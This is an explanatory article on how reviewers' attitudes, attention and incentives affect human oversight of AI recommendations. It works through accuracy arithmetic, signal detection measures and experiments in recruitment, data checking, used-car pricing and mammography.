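# How Worker Attitudes Toward AI Affect Human Oversight of AI Decisions

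## The reviewer's task and how its quality is measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, overrule or stop it. Employers, hospitals, courts and public agencies use it when software helps make decisions about people. The system produces a recommendation, and a reviewer checks it before it takes effect. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require such a check for high-risk uses. The value of the check depends partly on the system and partly on the reviewer. Reviewers' opinions of AI, fears for their jobs, training and exposure to blame may all affect which mistakes they catch and which sound recommendations they reject.

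Recruitment is a typical setting. A recruiter has a job description and five résumés, and must pick three applicants to interview. An AI system recommends some of the five, and the recruiter can follow its recommendations or choose differently. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kyra Wilson and colleagues gave this task to 528 online participants. Four of the five applicants were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the researchers controlled how strongly the simulated AI favoured one group. With no suggestions, or neutral ones, participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the suggestions were severely biased, participants followed them around 90% of the time. The participants came from a survey platform and had no real vacancy to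 fill, so the figure may not apply to a working HR department. But the arrangement is common. Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review.

The recruiter's basic choice is whether to accept the recommendation or override it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also lists halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision to someone else and, over a longer period, retraining or redesigning the system. All of these interventions require enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. Control can be missing even where an organisation chart provides for it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for EU institutions, points out that reviewers may hold back from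 overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It also gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Reviewers' attitudes toward AI are distinct from their reliance on it. An attitude toward AI is a general liking or distrust, usually measured by questionnaire. Trust is a more specific attitude, the belief that a particular system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether reviewers accept or override the system's recommendations. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) stresses that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision.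 A recruiter who dislikes the software may still accept its shortlist when forty more are waiting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and reaches a similar conclusion, that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice. Studies therefore need to test whether attitudes predict reliance at all.

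### Two directions of failure

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on its lack of an alarm, instead of checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work that grew out of research on aircraft cockpits. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary information, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. A recruiter makes an error of commission by rejecting an applicant the software marked as unlicensed, although the licence is listed on the second page of the résumé. If the software fails to flag a false qualification and the recruiter looks no further, that is an error of omission. In a yes/no task, no alarm amounts to a recommendation ("nothing wrong here"), so the same count can include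 both kinds of error.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person, or when the advice is better than one's own judgement. The term dates to 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative.

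Both terms describe tendencies, which can't be read directly from a record of decisions because it contains only outcomes. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the machine, or may have studied the case and made the same mistake independently. A reviewer who rejects a correct recommendation may dislike algorithms, or may have misread the file. Researchers can start by counting these outcomes, but they need an experiment to explain them.

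For the count, each recommendation is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it:

| | AI recommendation correct | AI recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Right decision | Missed error (undercorrection) |
| **Reviewer rejects** | Spoiled answer (overcorrection) | Fixed error |

Three rates give the values in the table. The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of all recommendations that are wrong. The undercorrection rate, *u*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts. The overcorrection rate, *o*, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses *u* and *o* to score participants in an experiment on checking data that an AI had supposedly extracted. Because the two rates have different denominators and most deployed systems are right more often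 than wrong, a small *o* can represent many more cases than a large *u*.

### The arithmetic of review

A final decision is right if the reviewer accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one. For yes/no decisions this gives

accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *o*) + *e*(1 − *u*).

The restriction to yes/no decisions matters because a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. With more than two options, a reviewer can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

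Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right, so *e* is 10%, and the reviewer misses 40% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct recommendations. The reviewer fixes 60 of the 100 errors but turns 90 of the 900 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. That leaves 810 + 60 = 870 right decisions, so the review lowers accuracy from 90% to 87% even though the reviewer caught most of the machine's errors.

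Review raises accuracy only when the errors fixed outnumber the answers spoiled, that is, when *e*(1 − *u*) is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*. Rearranged, the condition is

*o* < *e*(1 − *u*) / (1 − *e*).

In the example, the break-even overcorrection rate is 0.06 / 0.9, or about 6.7%, so the reviewer can reject at most 60 of the 900 correct recommendations. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to keep *o* below 11.1%. This limit falls as the AI improves. If the system were right 98% of the time and the reviewer still missed 40% of its errors, the limit would be about 1.2%. In practice, *u* and *o* would probably change with *e*, because people tend to rely too much on highly reliable systems and too little on weak ones, as Schoeffer and colleagues note from earlier work.

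A recent experiment resembles the invented example but had a worse result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. Each saw 16 listings with AI advice, chosen so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions, correcting an error in 9.7% of all decisions and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in 20.8%. That gives a *u* of about 61% and an *o* of about 28%, against a break-even *o* of about 13%. Accuracy after review was roughly 64%, eleven points below the 75% participants would have scored by accepting all the advice. The experiment used lay people and one difficult task, so it doesn't show how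 a professional valuer would have done.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, and organisations often have good reason not to. Suppose an AI system has marked 1,000 head scans as free of bleeding, with the same rates as before. A missed error here is a patient with an untreated haemorrhage. A needless override sends a healthy patient's scan for a second reading. Let the missed error cost *k* times as much as the needless override. Accepting all the recommendations then costs 100*k*, while review costs 40*k* + 90, so review pays once *k* exceeds 1.5. If a missed bleed is five times as costly, review cuts the total from 500 units to 290, although accuracy still drops by three points. The break-even condition becomes

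*o* < *k* × *e*(1 − *u*) / (1 − *e*),

which at *k* = 5 tolerates an overcorrection rate of about 33%.

A needless override can also do more harm than a missed error. If the system recommends whom to interview, a missed error may waste an hour with an unsuitable applicant, while a needless override denies a suitable one the chance of a job. A system that issues both positive and negative recommendations needs a separate calculation of this ratio for each type, because errors in the two types seldom do the same damage.

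Reviewers can usually lower *u* at the price of a higher *o*, simply by rejecting more readily. Signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a signal from background noise, separates this readiness from skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Skill is the reviewer's sensitivity, written *d′*: how well they tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Readiness is the criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they reject. Under the theory's standard assumptions (two normal distributions with equal spread),

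*d′* = *z*(1 − *u*) − *z*(*o*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the cases apart at all.

The reviewer in the worked example has a *d′* of about 1.5. If this person becomes less willing to reject the AI's answers, so that *o* falls from 10% to 3%, but has the same skill, they fix only about 36 of the 100 errors but spoil just 27 correct answers. Accuracy rises to 90.9%, slightly better than the AI alone. But if a missed error counts five times as much as a needless override, the 64 missed errors and 27 needless overrides bring the total loss to 347 units, up from 290. Neither threshold is right in general. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome, and adds that a person working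 with an alert system should use two criteria, one for when the system has raised an alert and one for when it has not.

The right remedy depends on whether the problem is the reviewer's threshold or their sensitivity. A reviewer with a poorly placed threshold may need only clearer instructions about which mistakes matter, but such instructions will not fix low sensitivity. The used-car results are an example of low sensitivity, since pooled across participants they correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.3. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related distinction in terms of payoffs. It compares real decision-makers with a rational one who faces the same task, and divides the shortfall into a loss from misplaced reliance and a loss from failing to tell the cases apart.

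### Why an override rate is not enough

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, because it requires only a log of what the AI recommended and what the reviewer decided. In the notation above it equals (1 − *e*)*o* + *e*(1 − *u*), a sum of harmful and helpful overrides, and the log alone does not reveal the mix. Three reviewers who each override 150 of the same 1,000 recommendations can produce very different results:

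| Reviewer | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Override rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 90 | 15% | 87% |
| More discerning | 90 | 60 | 15% | 93% |
| Rejects at random | 15 | 135 | 15% | 78% |

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If a system is right 99% of the time, a flawless reviewer would override 1% of its recommendations, but so would a reviewer who rejected one in every hundred without reading any of them.

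Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants only the AI's overall verdict, and showed others that verdict plus separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. Participants who saw the fuller version overrode the AI less often (about 26% of the time, versus 35%) and were more accurate (66.9% versus 61.8%), but they caught a smaller share of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). That last difference could be chance, since the test across all four versions of the display did not detect a difference in error catching. The data do show people agreeing with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people accept more recommendations, without improving their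 ability to spot the bad ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that equal accuracy and equal agreement can hide a difference in the reviewer's criterion.

In a yes/no task, the agreement rate, which is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, is 100% minus the override rate, so it has all of these problems. It also can't show whether a recruiter who chose the applicant the software favoured was following the advice or had preferred that applicant all along. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that avoid this last problem by recording a first answer before the advice appears. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their initial answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move toward the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis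 reviewed, 20 used a two-step procedure of this kind. However, workplaces often have no first answer to record, and switching can make a decision worse.

Visible effort is also an unreliable measure of oversight quality. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code, found participants running tests and inspecting outputs without ever producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording correction rates, the reasons for each rejection and the time reviewers spend, along with qualitative reviews of individual cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight.

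Case reviews are unavoidable anyway, because *u* and *o* cannot be calculated until someone has established which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters settle this in advance. For the used cars, three independent automotive experts determined the right answer for each listing. In hiring, there may be no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the problem that an employer's reviewer and an AI provider may interpret fairness differently, which leaves it unclear whose standard defines an error. Wilson's experiment has a similar difficulty. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so choosing one over another was not a mistake in itself, and the bias became visible only when the researchers added up the choices across many shortlists.

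## Whether liking or distrusting AI predicts error catching

Beck and colleagues tested whether people who distrust AI catch more of its errors, using 2,784 online workers and a task that involved copying figures from company reports. This allows a cleaner test than choosing among job applicants because the task has an agreed right answer. They concluded that sceptics review better. That was true in this task, but the advantage depended heavily on how many of the AI's suggestions were wrong.

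### The emissions experiment

Each participant checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, wrote these statements, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

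The researchers randomised three features of the task. Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones, to test whether early impressions last. Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted toward the scores, four of which had wrong suggestions.

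The researchers measured attitudes but did not randomise them. A week before the task, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation on a seven-point scale. The researchers invited them all to do the task, but only 1,230 completed it, so the remaining places went to people who had no attitude score. The attitude results therefore come from 44% of the sample. The abstract of the 2025 preprint did not mention that only a subset took the survey, but the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), does.

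The researchers divided the scored participants into quarters by their attitude toward AI. The two quarters with the least favourable views flagged more suggestions as wrong. They missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions, and they were more accurate overall. The link between favourable attitudes and lower accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

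*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation containing an earlier version of the analysis, reports that participants at or above the median for liking AI had about 38% higher odds of missing an error than those below it, and about 11% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion. If those below the median missed a third of the errors and rejected a third of the correct suggestions, which would fit the overall accuracy of about 67%, those at or above it would miss about 41% and reject about 31%. Their accuracy would be about three points lower.

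The dissertation's figures don't support the claim, made in both versions of the paper, that attitudes are the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. In the dissertation's model of missed errors, the coefficient for attitude is 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the difference between Black and Asian participants and about 0.6 for the difference between participants who spent the least time on the task and everyone else. The later analysis splits attitudes into quarters instead of halves, which may produce larger contrasts between the extremes. But the type of error clearly mattered more than attitude. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

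The people without attitude scores performed much like those who liked AI. If their opinions were as mixed as everyone else's, their results should have fallen in the middle. Perhaps they liked AI more than average, or people who respond to two invitations a week apart are unusually careful.

Having to type a correction made participants less willing to flag errors. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for participants who only had to mark errors. Because there were four wrong suggestions for every three correct ones, accuracy could rise only if the rate of rejecting correct suggestions fell by at least a third more than the rate of missing errors rose. The gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, so the extra effort probably had little effect on accuracy. The same change in behaviour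 would benefit accuracy more if the system were usually right. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that people who flag errors don't create extra work for themselves.

The bonus made no meaningful difference, but it was small and only one participant in ten could win it, so the result is weak evidence of how pay affects employees. The researchers also suspect that participants were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited their scores, since money would not have helped someone who didn't understand the reporting rules.

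### How the error rate favoured sceptics

Wrong suggestions made up 57% of those that counted toward the scores. Few organisations would knowingly deploy a system with that error rate. The test rewards people who reject suggestions readily, because a participant who marked every suggestion as incorrect without reading it would score 57%, while one who accepted everything would score 43%.

Two invented reviewers show how much this matters. The trusting reviewer misses 45% of errors and rejects 15% of correct recommendations (*u* = 45%, *o* = 15%). The sceptical reviewer misses 30% and rejects 30%. Putting these rates into the accuracy formula gives:

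| AI error rate | Accepting everything | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% (four in seven) | 43% | 68% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 25% | 75% | 77.5% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 83.5% | 70% |

The sceptical reviewer is two percentage points more accurate than the trusting one in conditions like those of the emissions experiment, but 13.5 points less accurate when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Both reviewers behave the same way in each case. At the 5% error rate, 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors, of which the sceptic catches 35 and the trusting reviewer 27 or 28. But the sceptic also changes 285 correct answers to wrong ones, twice as many as the trusting reviewer.

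The trusting reviewer is slightly better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, with a *d′* of about 1.16 against the sceptic's 1.05. The sceptic rejects recommendations more readily, which helps when most of them are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, it helps only if a missed error does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless override.

The dissertation's estimates give a similar result. If the sceptical half missed a third of the errors and rejected a third of the correct suggestions, as assumed earlier, they would lose their lead once the AI's error rate fell below about 25%. At 5% they would trail the people who liked AI by about two points. This assumes that both groups would keep the same habits with a better system, which is doubtful. The same rough figures give the sceptics a *d′* of 0.86, against 0.73 for the people who liked AI, so the sceptics may have done better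 partly because they were better at telling errors from correct suggestions, and not only because they rejected more.

### Trust as a weight on evidence

Reviewers usually have some evidence of their own, and must decide how much the AI's advice should add to it. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this step for a worker choosing between two answers. The worker's own evidence is a number, *ℓ*<sub>H</sub>, which is positive if it favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second. It lies further from zero the stronger the evidence is. The AI's evidence, *ℓ*<sub>A</sub>, works the same way. (Both are log-likelihood ratios, the standard statistical measure of how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another.) A worker who treats the two as independent calculates

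*ℓ*<sub>H</sub> + *β* × *ℓ*<sub>A</sub>

and picks the first answer if the total is positive. The multiplier *β* is the worker's trust. At *β* = 1 the worker takes the AI's evidence at face value, and at *β* = 0.5 the worker counts it at half its strength.

Workers who simply add the AI's judgment to their own go wrong when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a degree from a famous university impresses a recruiter, and the software recommends the applicant largely because of that degree. If the recruiter treats the recommendation as a second opinion, the degree counts twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues define overlap, *λ*, as the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. A fully rational worker would allow for the overlap and do at least as well, on average, as either the worker or the AI alone, but a worker who ignores it can do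 worse with the AI's help than without it.

Distrust gives such a worker some protection, because it shrinks the evidence that the worker is counting twice. It also shrinks whatever the AI has to add. Kong and colleagues' formula for accuracy shows the trade-off in two invented deployments. In both, the worker is right 76% of the time alone and ignores the overlap completely:

| Deployment | AI alone | Worker at half trust (*β* = 0.5) | Worker at full trust (*β* = 1) |
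|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, 90% overlap | 65.1% | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| Strong AI, 10% overlap | 89.0% | 89.2% | 90.6% |

The weak AI mostly repeats what the worker already knows, so its advice lowers accuracy, though less for the less trusting worker. With the strong AI, the less trusting worker is about a point and a half less accurate than the more trusting one, so no single level of trust is best for both AIs. If a worker ignores overlap, advice can lower accuracy only when *λ*, the share of the AI's evidence that duplicates the worker's own, exceeds 1 − *β*/2, where *β* is the worker's level of trust. That threshold is one half at full trust and three quarters at half trust.

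To estimate trust in practice, Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, an existing experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then again after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 315 workers and 2,199 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, even though the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a rational worker would (*β* = 0.285).

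How much this discount hurt accuracy depended on the model. Workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers using Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kong and colleagues then simulated a better-calibrated worker, using a rule that settled each disagreement based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. They attribute this to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

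ChatBench doesn't test whether distrust protects against harm, because the estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the workers' level of trust, harm would require an overlap above about 86%. ChatBench also can't show that the workers disliked AI, because Kong and colleagues infer *β* from people's answers, and someone may discount good advice because they are overconfident in their own judgement.

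### Experiments that change beliefs about an AI

Trust measured by questionnaire predicts reliance to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people more inclined to trust automation expected an AI to be more accurate before they had seen any of its results.

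These are correlations, like the attitude results in the emissions experiment. Sceptics may also be more careful, know more about the task or fear for their jobs, any of which could affect how they review. A causal test has to change trust in a randomly chosen group of people. General liking for AI is hard to change in a short experiment, but researchers can change what people believe about the accuracy of a particular system.

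In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants tried to identify the honest contestant in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's answer for each and could keep their own or switch to the AI's. The AI was right for 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, and only some participants learned its accuracy.

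Participants who didn't know the 20% adviser's record relied on it so much that they did worse than they had alone. Those who knew its record relied on it less and avoided that loss. Participants also relied less on the 40% adviser when they knew its record, but knowing the 60% adviser's record made little difference. Participants said they expected the AI to be more accurate than the two weaker advisers were, and about as accurate as the best one.

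This is good evidence that beliefs about accuracy affect reliance, since participants in each comparison saw the same transcripts and the same advice. It is weaker evidence about error catching, because people can improve their results simply by ignoring an adviser that is wrong four times out of five.

Telling people about an AI's accuracy can also fail to change how accurate they think it is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes an experiment in which 377 people estimated the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The AI was right for 76% of the 160 photographs. One group learned this and some details of how the system worked, while the other learned nothing about it. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the uninformed group at 67%. The two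 groups also revised their estimates by similar amounts and were about equally accurate. The information raised people's confidence in "over 21" recommendations by about six points but did not clearly change how they used them. Because it barely changed beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, the experiment is a weak test of whether beliefs drive reliance.

People can also learn about an AI from its track record, provided they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. The researchers varied how often an AI adviser argued for the right answer in the early conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful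 AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the AI's record made no difference to how often it persuaded people.

The questions were hard enough that participants had little chance of noticing bad advice unaided. In a pretest, students choosing between two options got only 47% right. Participants also relied heavily on the AI from the start, without first seeing that it had a good track record, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

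This may explain why early errors had no effect in the emissions experiment. Participants who began with three wrong suggestions treated the next seven much as those who began with three correct ones did. The first group had to find the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to think less of the AI.

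## Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Reviewers can accept wrong advice without liking AI or trusting it much. Their attention may drift when errors are rare, and checking takes effort and seldom seems worthwhile. Seeing the AI's answer can also shift their judgement toward it, and a run of good advice can make them too confident in the next piece. These causes usually act together, and few experiments separate them.

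### Attention when errors are rare

If an AI system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day meets an error about once every two days, and nearly every check confirms the AI's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that people in this position lose track of what the system is doing. It cites Bainbridge (1983), who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine handles, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. It is a position paper and offers this explanation without testing it in a new experiment.

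Eye-tracking offers more direct evidence that AI advice affects how closely reviewers look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a study of breast X-rays in which the AI wrongly indicated that some cancers were absent. In those cases, readers looked at the images for less time, and their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. The study shows attention changing from case to case, which is different from a decline over weeks as errors become rarer.

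Before the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described that slower decline. One had examined the system's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One of them noticed after discovering that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

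In the experiment too, a visible failure restored participants' attention. They readily identified faulty code when it failed a check, but often missed defects that produced no such signal. Better automatic tests would therefore help with the errors they can detect, but reviewers would still have to find the rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Employers could also plant known errors among the real cases so that reviewers encounter mistakes more often.

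### The cost of checking

Some lapses in checking are deliberate. The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked less when they were rushed or when little was at stake, and participants in Beck and colleagues' study flagged fewer errors when they had to type a correction for each one. Dell'Acqua models this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and then tests the model on recruiters.

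In the model, a reviewer can accept the AI's answer or investigate. Investigating always reveals the right answer but lowers the reviewer's payoff by *C*. If a right decision is worth 1, investigating yields 1 − *C*, while accepting yields the probability that the AI is right. The reviewer therefore investigates only when the probability of an AI error is greater than *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.1 and every recommendation carries the same risk of error. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the reviewer investigates every case and gets them all right. If the AI's error rate falls to 8%, the reviewer stops investigating and accuracy drops to 92%. The reviewer is slightly better off, because the saved effort is worth more than the lost accuracy, but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off.

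The model depends heavily on the assumption that investigation always works, which Dell'Acqua makes to keep the mathematics simple. A reviewer whose investigations often fail loses much less by accepting a good AI's answer.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose mathematical skills the OECD had tested in an international survey, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The table covers the last 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed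 an attention check. The accuracy and time figures for the AI groups are the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

| AI assistance | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua states in the abstract that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate than those with the worse one. The gap in the accuracy of their interview decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference is clearer only on a ten-point score that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, and even there its statistical significance is borderline (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06). Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage mainly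 to experienced recruiters, but the subgroup estimates are imprecise.

The effect on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, while those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a weak AI increases effort than that a good one reduces it. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

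Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have scored about 11 points higher by accepting all of its advice, so their mistake was to intervene too much. Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One description said the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other said it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives or more engaging tasks might keep reviewers alert, but the experiment did not vary either.

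Reviewers might also try less hard if checking a machine's work feels less worthwhile than checking a person's. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested a related idea in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants all rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water, but half read that AI-powered marketing software had written them and half that a marketing professional had. Participants also rated how meaningful they found the task before and after evaluating the slogans, and at the end they could offer a slogan of their own.

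The AI label lowered the sense of meaning by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, an effect that was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the samples from the two countries. The label also made people less likely to offer a slogan, by 3.4 percentage points from a base of about 26%. Most of that drop came from the Dutch sample, where it was about 4.5 points. In the American sample it was less than one point and not significant, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Nikolova and colleagues note that Abel and Johnson found the reverse in an earlier experiment. People who believed an AI had written a story transcribed about 19% more words in a follow-up task, but that comparison included only people who had chosen to continue.

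This bears on reviewing only indirectly. Offering a slogan is voluntary extra work, and the experiment included no errors to catch and did not measure how carefully people evaluated the slogans. Participants also trusted the supposed AI author less and rated its slogans slightly lower, which does not suggest over-acceptance. The reluctance to contribute might still matter at work, for example if a reviewer recognises that an AI's draft is poor but doesn't bother to write a better one.

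### The AI's answer as a starting point

In most workplaces the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming a view. This is likely to cause what psychologists call anchoring, where people start from the first answer they see and adjust too little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI's suggestion. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. It was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

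| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread over half the images. The inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested an image was more suspicious than it was. That mistake could lead to further tests for a healthy patient.

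The gap between the two columns is an imperfect measure of anchoring. It compares readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misread alone. Some of the movement toward the AI may also have been reasonable. A radiologist torn between two categories should lean toward the choice of an adviser who is usually right, even though this will sometimes lead to an error. The bias is only the movement beyond this reasonable amount, and measuring it requires radiologists to read the same images without the AI.

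Experiments like this one also provide little evidence about whether AI helps overall, because their designers choose how often the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence and finds that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs. The evidence of benefit in cancer screening is stronger. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Radiologists may well have accepted some wrong advice in that trial too, but the AI's help outweighed any harm this did.

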